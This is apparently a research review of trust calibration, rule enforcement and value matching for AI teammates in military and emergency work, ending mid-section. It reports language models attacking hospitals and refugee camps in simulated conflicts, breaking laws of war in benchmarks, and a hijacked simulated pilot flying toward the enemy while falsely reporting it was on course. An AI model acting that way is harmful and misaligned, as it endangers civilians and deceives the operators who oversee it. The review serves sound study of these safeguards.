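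Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could inspect a picture themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its reliability dropped to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the change. It was then better for participants to inspect the pictures themselves, since those who did were right about 86% of the time.

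One group received no warnings. The others received a red warning triangle, a falling tone, the message "This choice might not be a good idea", or a cartoon drone with expressive eyes. The visual warnings stayed on the screen for two seconds. The results below come from the last six checkpoints, all during the storm.

| Warning | Inspected by hand | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
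| Triangle | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 42% | 65% |
| Message | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon | 37% | 62% |

Despite the storm and the falling indicator, people who got no warning inspected by hand only slightly more often than they had in good weather, and the increase was not statistically significant. This conflicts with earlier studies in which a continuous display of reliability did help. Okamura and Yamada suggest that their participants saw the indicator fall but had too little time to learn what this meant for the drone's results.

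The written message worked best. People who received it inspected by hand significantly more often than those without a warning, and were significantly better at telling which roads had potholes. The share of correct reports rose from 60% to 72%, which was not statistically significant but is about the gain one would expect. If people are right 86% of the time by hand and the drone is right half the time, inspecting by hand 22% of the time should produce 58% correct reports, and doing so 63% of the time should produce 73%. A larger experiment would probably confirm the improvement.

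The designers expected an inspection to take about 15 seconds by hand and 10 with the drone. At those speeds, the message group's extra manual checks would add about two seconds per checkpoint on average. Okamura and Yamada suspect the message worked better than the other warnings because it referred to the person's choice and so pointed to what they could do next.

Several things limit how far this result applies to a crew under attack. The warning came just after the participant had chosen, and only after repeated overtrust, so it could correct a habit but not prevent a first mistake. The experimenters also controlled the drone's reliability and knew that people would do better than the drone. A real system would have to estimate both, and wrong estimates could produce false warnings, from which operators could learn to ignore later ones. The results also exclude 78 of the 194 participants,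 who steered the drone off course and didn't get far enough to be counted.

Some participants may have obeyed the message without understanding that the storm had made the drone unreliable. Their obedience would still help as long as the warnings were right, but they would be relying on a second machine, the system issuing the warnings, instead of overtrusting the drone.

### Measuring the reward lost to poor calibration

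Okamura and Yamada's program compared the agent's reliability with the person's under given conditions. Henrique and Santos propose judging each opinion separately. They use a contextual bandit, a type of program that learns from the rewards of its past choices which option works best in which circumstances. It uses the details of the case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and the team's provisional decision to estimate the best answer, then marks each opinion that matches that answer as one to trust.

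They also define a measure of how badly a team's trust was calibrated over a series of decisions:

calibration distance = best possible total reward − total reward obtained

If each correct call earns one point, the selective operator in the worked example loses 19 points out of 100 and the more trusting operator loses 19.8. Unlike a simple count of errors, this measure can weight calls by their stakes, so that a missed missile loses more points than a missed decoy.

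The measure also includes losses that have little to do with trust. In the example, the operator with perfectly calibrated trust still loses 6 points because neither the operator nor the agent had the right answer on six tracks. The measure, like Guo and Yang's model of trust, also works only if someone learns the right answer.

Henrique and Santos tested the program on data from three earlier studies of people who made decisions with AI advice. Following its choices would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than those people got. But none of them saw the program's marks, so the result measures only how well it chose. Henrique and Santos say its effect on real users still needs testing.

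If such a program became very accurate, there would also be no clear reason to pass its answer back to the operator as advice about trust. Nalisnick and colleagues make a similar point about programs that assign cases to a person or an AI. If the program needed a full description of how everyone on the team behaves, it could make the predictions itself and the team would be unnecessary.

### Changing when and how often advice appears

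In the alien-medicine experiments described earlier, answering before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance under time pressure but took longer and barely changed accuracy. Requiring everyone to answer first would be a poor use of time, but Swaroop and colleagues also looked at whether it helped some people more than others.

In one study, researchers split participants into two equal groups by how often they followed bad recommendations. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which group they would be in for the next ten. Personality questionnaires were much less useful, with no statistically significant links to over-reliance. A system would therefore probably have to monitor operators at work to identify who tends to rely on it too much.

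Swaroop and colleagues compared showing AI advice before and after people gave their own answer, using participants who saw a random mix of formats under time pressure. Among those prone to over-reliance, accuracy on hard puzzles was 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The order made little difference to their accuracy on easy puzzles. The other participants were about as accurate either way and worked faster when the advice came first.

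This suggests that an emergency dispatch system could show its advice at once for simple calls, and ask dispatchers who often accept bad advice to answer first on difficult ones. The system would have to recognise a difficult call, perhaps from its own uncertainty. The evidence for this approach is thin. Swaroop and colleagues ran the comparison as an exploratory analysis, each group probably had only about two dozen people, and nobody in the experiment used a system that adapted in this way. Answering first was also slower. Across everyone who saw the mix, it took 66 seconds per puzzle under time pressure, compared with 43 when the advice came first, and few missile crews would have the extra 23 seconds.

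A system can also withhold its advice in some cases. In a study by Noti and Chen, described by Swaroop and colleagues, people predicting reoffending saw the AI's recommendation only when a program estimated that the AI was more likely to be right than they were. This improved the combined results of the people and the AI. Withholding advice could also save time because people have less to read, but it depends on good data about where people make mistakes.

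People may give more weight to advice they get only some of the time, though. In the alien-medicine experiment, some people always saw advice with the question, while others saw advice on only some puzzles. Without time pressure, the second group followed more of the bad recommendations shown with the question. Under time pressure this difference disappeared, perhaps because people were already relying heavily on the AI.

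### Training before the mission

Training takes hours beforehand but need not take any time during an attack. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of training in thirty teams of three. Each team flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed targets on the ground. Two participants served as navigator and photographer, and they believed the pilot was a computer program. The pilot was actually an experimenter in another room who followed a script.

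All teams studied slides for 30 minutes and flew a 40-minute practice mission. Ten teams received only this basic training. Another ten received coordination training, in which the pilot passed on or asked for important information after 20 seconds instead of 60 during practice. This was meant to get people into the habit of sharing information before a teammate had to ask. The last ten teams received trust-calibration training. They learned that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they might have to repeat their messages. During practice, the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher told them to send the message again.

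The teams then flew five 40-minute missions, with two failures in every mission after the first. Some failures affected equipment, such as a display. Others were errors by the pilot, such as misunderstanding messages or applying the wrong speed and altitude. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards an enemy location while reporting that it was on course.

Teams with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures than teams with basic training. They also dealt with targets more efficiently, as measured by a score that depended mainly on speed, and volunteered more information relative to how much they asked for. Reported trust in the pilot did not differ significantly between the two groups.

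Trust-calibration training had almost the opposite result. After the last mission, teams that received it agreed more strongly than the others with the statement that they trusted the pilot. But they did not perform significantly better than teams with basic training, and their ratings of the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill on a longer questionnaire were not significantly different.

Johnson and colleagues interpret the higher trust as a sign that the training had set realistic expectations, which is possible because a failure is less of a shock to someone who expects it. But the experiment did not test whether trust matched the pilot's reliability. These participants had just seen the pilot fly towards the enemy while sending false reports, so their higher trust could equally be overtrust. Advice to persist with a faulty agent may also be harmful if someone has hijacked it, because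 the crew then needs to stop relying on it and alert someone else.

The benefit of coordination training also needs to be replicated. Johnson and colleagues expected the training to help with equipment failures, but it made no significant difference there and helped with the pilot's failures instead. With ten teams per group, an unexpected result is more likely to be due to chance than a predicted one. If the result is replicated, crews may gain more from practising how to exchange information with an agent than from lessons about how far to trust it.

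### Sensing stress and workload

An agent could also adapt its explanations to the operator's condition. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for emergency response that would measure brain activity, heart signals and eye movements. It would use these measurements to estimate the operator's workload, stress and emotion, and then their trust. An overloaded operator would get a brief summary, while one who seemed calm and trusting might get more detail.

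Fernando and colleagues have not tested this system on people and present it as a basis for later research. Part of the design could also make calibration worse. When the AI performs poorly, the researchers recommend corrective or reassuring explanations to recover trust, and confidence indicators to make the AI seem more competent. But an operator who trusts the agent less because it keeps making mistakes may already be well calibrated, and reassurance would then push them towards overtrust. The system would need to compare its estimate of the operator's trust with the agent's actual reliability before deciding whether to raise or lower that trust.

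In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tried to track trust during a mission. They asked 28 people to search for tornado survivors with four or eight simulated drones. The system recommended flight paths, which alternated between good and poor every three minutes. Participants pressed a key whenever their trust rose or fell.

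These ratings were related to what people did. For example, participants more often accepted recommendations without reading them when they had reported high trust. But the ratings were not meaningfully related to how well the missions went. Participants also often ignored the prompts to update their rating until a researcher reminded them, which is one reason to measure trust with a sensor instead. Participants wore a wrist sensor and sat in front of an eye tracker, but Hartzler and colleagues did not report results from either, so the experiment can't show whether such signals reveal trust.

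Participants did quite well without adaptive help. They read 81% of the sets of recommendations before responding, and were then significantly more likely to accept good recommendations than poor ones. They probably had time to check because the workload was fairly low, as Hartzler and colleagues acknowledge. But when a mission began with poor recommendations, participants rejected more of the good ones during that mission. An adaptive system would have to detect this undertrust too, and correct it without encouraging people to accept poor recommendations.

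## How are rules of conduct built into an AI teammate?

Displays and training help operators catch an agent's mistakes, but an operator with ten seconds to decide will still miss some. Designers therefore also give the agent constraints, which are rules that forbid or require an action regardless of its expected benefit, such as a rule never to fire on a hospital.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known early design is the ethical governor, a program that checks each attack a robot proposes before any weapon fires. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues demonstrated it in 2009 on a simulated drone. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor works in six steps.

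1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor data and maps into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It goes on only if the robot is sure enough of what the target is.
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and apply to every mission. Others come from the rules of engagement, a commander's instructions on when to use force. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
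4. It checks that at least one rule of engagement calls for the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Without one, it blocks the attack even if nothing forbids it.
5. It estimates the harm to civilians and buildings. It starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the aiming point that would do the least damage. If that is still too much for a target of this importance, it tries a less effective weapon.
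6. It releases the weapon if it has found an acceptable option. Otherwise it blocks the attack and reports why, so that the robot or a commander can make a new plan.

In one demonstration, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral. They were inside the permitted zone, but the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

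These demonstrations show that the software follows its rules, but not how it would perform in a real battle, because the simulated drone identified its targets correctly and the designers made up the weapons' damage figures. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback from the Pentagon and did not know whether it would use the design.

### Overriding the governor

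*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes how the operator works with the governor. Before a mission, the operator reads and accepts each rule that calls for lethal force, then types their name to take responsibility. During the mission, the operator can stop an attack immediately. It takes two people, ideally the operator and their superior, to allow an attack that the governor has blocked. The software shows them which rules the attack would break and sends a record of the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that leaving out this override may be wiser, so that the system can err only by holding fire.

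The published logic for overrides has a gap because an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator cancels a permitted attack, then a bus pulls up and the governor's decision changes to "do not fire". If the override is still on, it reverses that decision too, and the weapon can fire. A working version would need separate commands for stopping an attack and for allowing one.

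### Filters and limits on average harm

An action filter acts earlier than the governor. It removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, and the agent picks the best of the rest. Suppose an agent scores a large bomb at 10, a small bomb at 7 and holding fire at 0, and a rule forbids the large bomb. With a filter, the agent picks the small bomb immediately, whereas after a simple veto it would have to plan again. This saves time, but the agent may choose an action that only just complies with the rule, such as firing 101 metres from a school when the rule forbids firing within 100 metres.

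Researchers also enforce rules in civilian robots while they are running. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) does this for an assistive robot, using social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules that designers can easily change.

Constrained optimisation takes a different approach. It lets the agent do some harm but sets a limit on the total:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ *d*

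Here E means the average over many cases, cost is the harm to be limited, and *d* is the limit. A common way to solve this is to penalize the agent for each unit of harm and raise the penalty until average harm falls to *d*.

An invented example shows what a limit on average harm allows. A missile-defence agent protecting an airbase can intercept each missile over the sea, where it succeeds 80% of the time and the debris injures nobody, or over a town, where it succeeds 95% of the time but the debris injures 0.2 people on average. The limit is an average of 0.05 injuries per missile. The agent does best by intercepting a quarter of the missiles over the town, which reaches the limit and raises its success rate from 80% to about 84%. If the missiles are all alike, it can pick that quarter at random without doing any worse. If the limit applied to each interception separately, the agent would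 have to intercept every missile over the sea.

A limit on average harm can also allow a disaster. The agent would meet the same limit if one interception injured 50 people and the other 999 injured nobody. Limits of this kind make sense for harms that nobody can rule out, such as delays to ambulances. They are a poor substitute for a rule against attacking hospitals, because the agent could attack one and stay within the limit if it had been careful elsewhere.

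### Written rules for language models

Designers can give an agent built on a language model its rules in plain English, either in its instructions or during training. These rules are easy to write and change, and the model can apply them to situations that their writers never thought of. But it may misinterpret the rules or fail to follow them.

Models answer questions about the rules fairly accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on U.S. military documents about the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. The best models, including GPT-4o, got about 95% right, and the weakest got 81%. The models did worse on questions that required weighing competing values.

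A language model that knows a rule may still break it over a long series of decisions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in which a language model played all six countries for 14 turns, with each country taking up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Attacking a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, breaks one of the most basic laws of war. Gemini 2.5 did this at least once in 17% of its simulations, LLaMA 3.1 in 67%, and GPT-4o in about a third, even though GPT-4o had done so well on the multiple-choice questions.

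These rates look less extreme when measured per action. A simulation allowed up to 252 actions, and LLaMA 3.1 attacked civilian targets 3.5 times on average. If it used all its actions, about 1.4% of them were attacks on civilian targets. Even a low error rate per action can make a violation likely over a whole campaign.

An action filter could have prevented all of these attacks, because the list of actions clearly labelled the five civilian targets. It would have helped much less with ports, power stations and other sites with both military and civilian uses, which each model attacked about 15 to 17 times per simulation. Attacks on such sites can be lawful, depending on the harm to civilians and the military gain.

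Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, asked nine newer models to recommend a plan in 136 situations based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law 92% of the time, the other five large models 76% to 89%, and three small models that can run on a laptop 31% to 39%. The models that most often failed to mention the relevant law also broke it most often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations come from overlooking a rule. That is plausible, but the pattern doesn't show that overlooking rules causes violations, because a more capable model would probably be better at both spotting rules and making plans.

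Five of the models had a mode in which they reason at length before answering. Using it raised compliance in all five, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Part of this small gain could be scoring error, because three language models scored the answers and two of them were among the five being tested. The scoring models used checklists written by experts in military law, and in a test on 27 cases, they individually agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest a version that needs less computation, in which the model is instructed to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything.

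Even the small models needed about 30 seconds per decision on a laptop, six times the five-second limit that Li and colleagues set for combat. Compressing them cut this to between 17 and 20 seconds but made them much worse at following the law, with one model's compliance falling from 31% to 7.5%. A crew that needed an answer in seconds from a portable computer would therefore have had to accept a model that usually broke the rules. Newer small models may be better.

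Johns and colleagues recommend a separate program that checks a model's output against the rules and passes doubtful cases to a person. This brings back the basic structure of the governor, with a language model proposing the actions.

### A worked example: checking 1,000 targets

Suppose a military has a list of 1,000 candidate targets, and 20 of them are protected sites such as schools and hospitals. A checker catches 95% of the protected sites and wrongly blocks 3% of the other targets.

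| | Cleared | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Protected sites (20) | 1 | 19 |
| Legitimate targets (980) | 951 | 29 |
| Total | 952 | 48 |

The checker cuts the number of protected sites at risk from 20 to one, but the remaining one is very hard to find. Operators who review the cleared targets will almost never see an error, so they have little reason to keep looking carefully. At 20 seconds per target, the time one Israeli officer described for Lavender, reviewing them all would take more than five hours. A spot check wouldn't help much either, because a random sample of 300 cleared targets has about a two in three chance of containing no errors, which would make the checker look perfect.

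The blocked targets cause the opposite problem. About 60% of them are legitimate, so an operator who looks into them will find that the checker is usually wrong when it blocks something. The operator could then override it too readily, as crews learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. Overriding two of the 19 correct blocks would raise the number of protected sites attacked from one to three. Arkin's requirement for two people and a record sent to lawyers makes most sense for blocked targets, where a careless override can do more damage than the checker's misses.

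If a second checker also caught 95% of protected sites, and its errors were unrelated to the first checker's, it would have only a 5% chance of missing the site the first one missed. But if both relied on the same outdated database, as in Minab, they would probably miss the same site.

The example also shows why a rule about overall accuracy is not enough. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a simulated autonomous weapon whose rules of engagement require its target classifier to have an overall accuracy of at least 88%. A classifier that labeled all 1,000 targets in the example legitimate would be 98% accurate, compared with 97% for the checker, yet it would miss every protected site. A better rule would set a separate limit on the share of protected sites that the classifier misses.

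### Where rules fail

Every rule depends on how accurately the agent identifies what is around it. The governor's designers assumed that robots would eventually be able to distinguish targets reliably in war and estimate their own certainty accurately. If the data list a school as a barracks, even a perfect rule against attacking schools will not protect it. A certainty threshold will help only if the agent detects that its identification is uncertain.

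When Li and colleagues removed more than 40% of the information in *WARBENCH*, the models tended to base their plans on whatever was left, such as the number of troops on each side, rather than ask for clarification or choose a safer plan. When reports conflicted, the models often picked one and ignored the others.

Rules can also conflict. The governor always puts prohibitions before obligations, so it holds fire in uncertain cases. This works well for a drone hunting for convoys, where a missed chance usually does little harm, but less well for a missile-defence crew, because holding fire may let a missile through. An ambulance dispatch system has no safe default. If two critical patients need the last ambulance, a rule never to delay a critical patient forbids every option, including doing nothing. The system then needs a way to decide who comes first.

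In *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023) think that designers may be able to code legal principles into an AI teammate, but that people should make judgements about social values. In their example of a bomb-disposal team, a legal principle might require the team to defuse the bomb without loss of life, while social values might favour sacrificing a life to defuse it if this would save many others.

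Proportionality is a legal principle, but applying it takes a value judgement. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but it gives no formula for "excessive". The governor's designers handled this with a table that rates a target's importance from 1 to 5 and sets the most damage each level can justify. A target at level 2 justifies low damage but not medium, and only level 5 justifies high damage. The designers said these values were hypothetical.

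A real military would have to choose the values, and would thereby make the moral decision in advance. Someone would have to decide that a convoy is a level 2 target and that the deaths of the people in the taxi count as low damage. The software would then apply those choices consistently, even in situations where the person who made them would have reconsidered.

Tests of language models face the same difficulty. One question in *ARMOR 2025* concerns an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead if this harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can give that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. In *WARBENCH*, where models had to propose plans, disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites, at 27%.

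### Measuring ethical difficulty

An agent that follows its rules in an empty desert may not do so in a crowded town, so a test result means little unless we know how hard the test was. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV that aims to measure both the ethical difficulty of a military situation and how well an autonomous system handles it. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations to develop tests, not weapons. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

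*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a DARPA-funded test of this kind. It probably comes from the ASIMOV programme, since the companies involved include Kitware, one of ASIMOV's seven contractors, and Duality, which said it was working with Kitware on the programme (Duality AI, 2025). *REBAR* breaks broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 things that a simulation can measure, such as whether a drone detects a vehicle. Each test has a difficulty between 0 and 100. The agent's score reflects the difficulty of the tests it passed, and a separate "confidence" figure gives the share of tests it passed.

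Diller and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that searched for military equipment and marked it as a target. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to civilians, even in tests rated as easy. Measuring only mission success would not have revealed this problem. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the drone where civilians are likely to be present. The failure is unsurprising, because their conditions for marking a target cover only whether it is identified correctly, not whether people are nearby.

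A test is rated only as difficult as its easiest feature. In Diller and colleagues' vehicle-detection example, a flight through dense fog rates 10 out of 100 if there is no rain. This rule stops an agent from getting too much credit for a pass, but it also means that some hard tests are rated as easy. Failed tests don't count toward the score. In another of their examples, an agent's score rises from 30 to 50 because it fails the easiest test, while its confidence falls from 100% to 66%, so a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the worse performance.

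Fog, rain and altitude also measure only how hard it is to see. A commander with a perfect view of the convoy and the taxi would still find it hard to decide what is right.

### Could machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Arkin built the governor because he thought robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, though not perfectly. Part of his case is that soldiers often behave badly under strain. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) cites a U.S. Army survey in which troops who were stressed, angry or grieving were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians. A robot doesn't get angry, and because it has no need to protect itself, it can wait to be sure of a target when a frightened soldier might shoot. IEEE Spectrum lists further advantages, including that robots can combine information from more sources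 before firing and can report violations by the people they work with.

The argument about self-protection is strong, but the advantage comes from keeping people out of range, which doesn't require an autonomous robot. A person who flies a drone from a distant base is not in danger either, and can also wait.

Better information helps only if the machine interprets it correctly, and the *WARBENCH* results give reason to doubt that it does. But the results can't settle Arkin's claim, which compares machines with soldiers. Testing it would require giving both the same cases. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 92% compliance is better or worse than soldiers would achieve.

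The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that nobody could fairly be blamed for a fully autonomous robot's war crimes. He argues that war requires someone to be responsible for each possible war crime, and that it would be unjust to blame a commander for what the robot decided. Arkin and colleagues reply that their system makes responsibility explicit, because the operator accepts each rule before the mission. That identifies who accepted responsibility, but holding the operator to it would still be unfair if they had no way to foresee what the robot would do.

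Andreas Matthias makes the related point that operators can't predict how machines that learn will behave. Arkin and colleagues answer that people can read the governor's list of rules, which never changes during a mission. That was a good answer for the governor of 2009, but it is much weaker for an agent built on a language model, because an operator can't tell from reading the model's written policy whether the model will follow it.

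A robot that obeys its rules can also do harm if the rules are bad. Arkin and colleagues want robots to refuse unlawful attacks, as soldiers may, but a robot can refuse only what its rules forbid. If a commander fills in the governor's table so that minor targets justify many civilian deaths, every robot with that table will apply it, whereas some soldiers might object.

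## What happens when an AI teammate is matched to its operator's values?

Fixed rules leave many choices open. If two soldiers arrive with equally serious wounds and a medic can treat only one, a rule to treat the most urgent patient first doesn't settle which one to treat, and experienced medics may choose differently. An agent that sorts casualties still has to pick one. Value matching means adjusting the agent so that its choices reflect the priorities of a particular person, usually the operator who would otherwise decide.

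DARPA (2022) announced the In the Moment programme to test this idea on decisions that have no agreed right answer. Turek (2024), who managed the programme, explains in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* that AI researchers often judge whether a system is trustworthy by technical measures such as its error rate. In the Moment instead examines human characteristics that designers could build into an agent, such as tolerance for risk or a habit of following rules. Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. This is closer to an act than to an attitude, which matters when interpreting the results.

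### From a medic's priorities to an agent's choices

The method starts with the medic, who works through invented triage cases that force a choice between priorities. The answers give a score for each decision attribute, meaning a measured priority of that person. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four attributes:

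- Affiliation focus is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- Merit focus is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- Personal safety is how much weight someone gives to their own safety when there is danger during triage.
- Search or stay is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones they have.

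The medic's scores become the agent's target. A language model then rates each option on each attribute from 0 to 1, and a simple program picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target.

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this method in detail. The model receives a definition of one attribute and five similar cases that already have ratings. It then rates all the options together and must write a reason before each rating, but it never makes the decision itself. Running the model several times and averaging the ratings makes the result more stable.

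An earlier version did let the model decide. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios and prompted small language models to imitate people with particular attributes, such as high or low fairness. The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, made the intended choice about half the time without instructions. With instructions and repeated sampling, it did so 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones. Another model, Falcon, hardly improved. The scenarios were also easy to interpret, because the researchers meant the link between each answer and its attribute to be obvious.

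Adams and colleagues moved the decision out of the model because models have preferences of their own. On questions about morality and on ratings of chatbot answers, models given the target in words were poor at imitating someone with low scores on everything, because training had pushed them towards high scores. Rating the options and measuring their distance from the target reduced this problem, but the new method still found the right match in only about 55% to 68% of cases, compared with roughly half for guessing. Those tests didn't involve triage, and most used small models that are now old. McVay and colleagues report that matched agents came significantly closer to their targets than an unmatched baseline on all four triage attributes.

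The ratings take longer to produce than a direct answer because the model needs a separate request for each attribute. Once they exist, the program can apply another medic's target to them almost immediately. A new casualty still needs new ratings, so this helps more when another medic takes command than when patients keep arriving.

### A worked example: two patients

Suppose a medic scores 0.8 on affiliation focus and can treat only one of two equally injured soldiers. One belongs to the medic's own unit and was wounded while rescuing a comrade. The other belongs to a different unit and crashed his vehicle through careless driving. The model rates treating the rescuer at 0.9 on affiliation and treating the driver at 0.3. These ratings differ from the medic's score by 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent treats the rescuer.

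Now add merit focus, on which the medic scores only 0.2. The model rates treating the rescuer at 0.8 on merit and treating the driver at 0.3. With two attributes, the distance is

√((affiliation rating − 0.8)² + (merit rating − 0.2)²)

| Option | Affiliation | Merit | Distance, affiliation only | Distance, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the rescuer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Treat the driver | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

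The agent now treats the driver, which is odd because the medic favours their own unit and cares little about who was to blame, so they would presumably still choose the rescuer. A low merit score most naturally means that the medic ignores merit, but the formula counts it against any option that rewards merit.

The outcome also depends on how much each attribute counts. The formula gives affiliation and merit equal weight. If the squared merit gap counted for less than about 69% as much as the squared affiliation gap, the agent would go back to treating the rescuer. Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later version that predicts how relevant each attribute is to the case, which could remove the problem if the predictions are good. Kitware builds the agents that use this method. (Another team, Molineaux, Weber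 and colleagues, in *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, took an approach based on comparing new cases with old ones.)

### What military medics thought of matched agents

CACI, a defence contractor, ran the evaluation, while other companies measured the attributes and built the agents. DARPA (2023) lists each company's role. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics. Their main results come from 64 of the 75 participants.

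Each participant first completed the assessment. The researchers then selected the targets most and least like that person's scores and showed the participant triage decisions by a matched agent, a mismatched agent and a baseline agent with no target. Participants rated their trust in each agent and said which of two agents they would rather delegate to.

Participants trusted an agent more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when agents differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several, so the match accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for several attributes).

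In the forced choices, however, participants preferred the matched agent to the baseline 85% of the time. Both results can be true because people differ a lot in how generously they rate any machine. One medic might give the matched agent 3 out of 5 and the baseline 2, while another gives them 5 and 4. Both prefer the matched agent, but the first medic's rating of it is lower than the second's rating of the baseline. A forced choice removes this difference between people, so an agent with even a small advantage can be chosen nearly every time.

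The medics had to pick one of the agents even if they wanted neither near a patient, so the 85% also doesn't show that they would hand over a decision. Kitware gives 85% as the programme's goal for its second phase, up from 60%, and that goal too is about preference over a baseline. A test that let medics keep the decision for themselves would be more informative.

McVay and colleagues say that the gap in alignment between matched and baseline agents was larger than the variation in people's attribute scores. This raises the question of how personal the match has to be. If medics resemble one another more than they resemble an unadjusted language model, they might also choose an agent set to the average medic over the baseline in most of those forced choices. The comparison with the baseline can't separate the benefit of matching a particular medic from the benefit of behaving like medics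 in general.

The attribute scores do seem to measure something real. In a virtual-reality exercise that gave participants more freedom to act, the scores predicted the order in which they treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat.

### The British trials

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's methods and equipment in trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants revealed their priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. They next reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" that either shared those priorities or didn't, and said whether they trusted it enough to delegate to it.

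The British researchers also studied how medics weigh a patient's likely length and quality of life. In the questions about affiliation, the patients had comparable injuries, so favouring a soldier with a similar background didn't mean passing over someone in greater need.

Participants learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI, which kept their general opinion of AI out of the results. But the trials therefore test whether people delegate to a like-minded medic, and a participant who would do so might refuse if they knew the medic was a language model.

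Dstl's March 2026 account gives no results, and Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that the analysis was still under way. The trials therefore can't yet confirm or weaken the American findings.

### Will people let a matched agent act for them?

A later experiment with civilians offered the option that the forced choices lacked. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain with a standard questionnaire. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas with advice from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation.

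For someone who put caring for others above achievement, the fully matched adviser said to go, because being there shows care. An adviser that matched only the decision also said to go, but because this would strengthen the person's reputation. An adviser that matched only the reasons said to stay home, because a lasting friendship doesn't require overextending oneself.

When participants chose whom they would ask for advice, they picked the adviser that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the fully matched one 31% and the one that matched only the decision 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that appeals to what they care about. But the researchers inferred each participant's decision from the questionnaire and never asked for their own answer to the dilemma. Some participants may have preferred staying home, in which case the adviser that matched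 only their reasons was also recommending the decision they preferred.

Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates, and this time they could refuse all three. They refused in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. Those who let an adviser act chose each of the three about equally often.

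So a full match did not make people noticeably more willing to give an agent control than a partial one did. The experiment can't show that values are irrelevant, because every adviser shared something with the participant. Participants also hadn't seen how the advisers would handle the new tasks. And screening job candidates is very different from battlefield triage, where a medic with forty casualties may have no good alternative to delegating.

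One exploratory finding was that people with stronger values, meaning a larger gap between the competing values in the questionnaire, were more likely to refuse advice and drafts. If this holds for medics, value matching may appeal least to people with the most distinctive priorities.

### Learning a person's values from their choices

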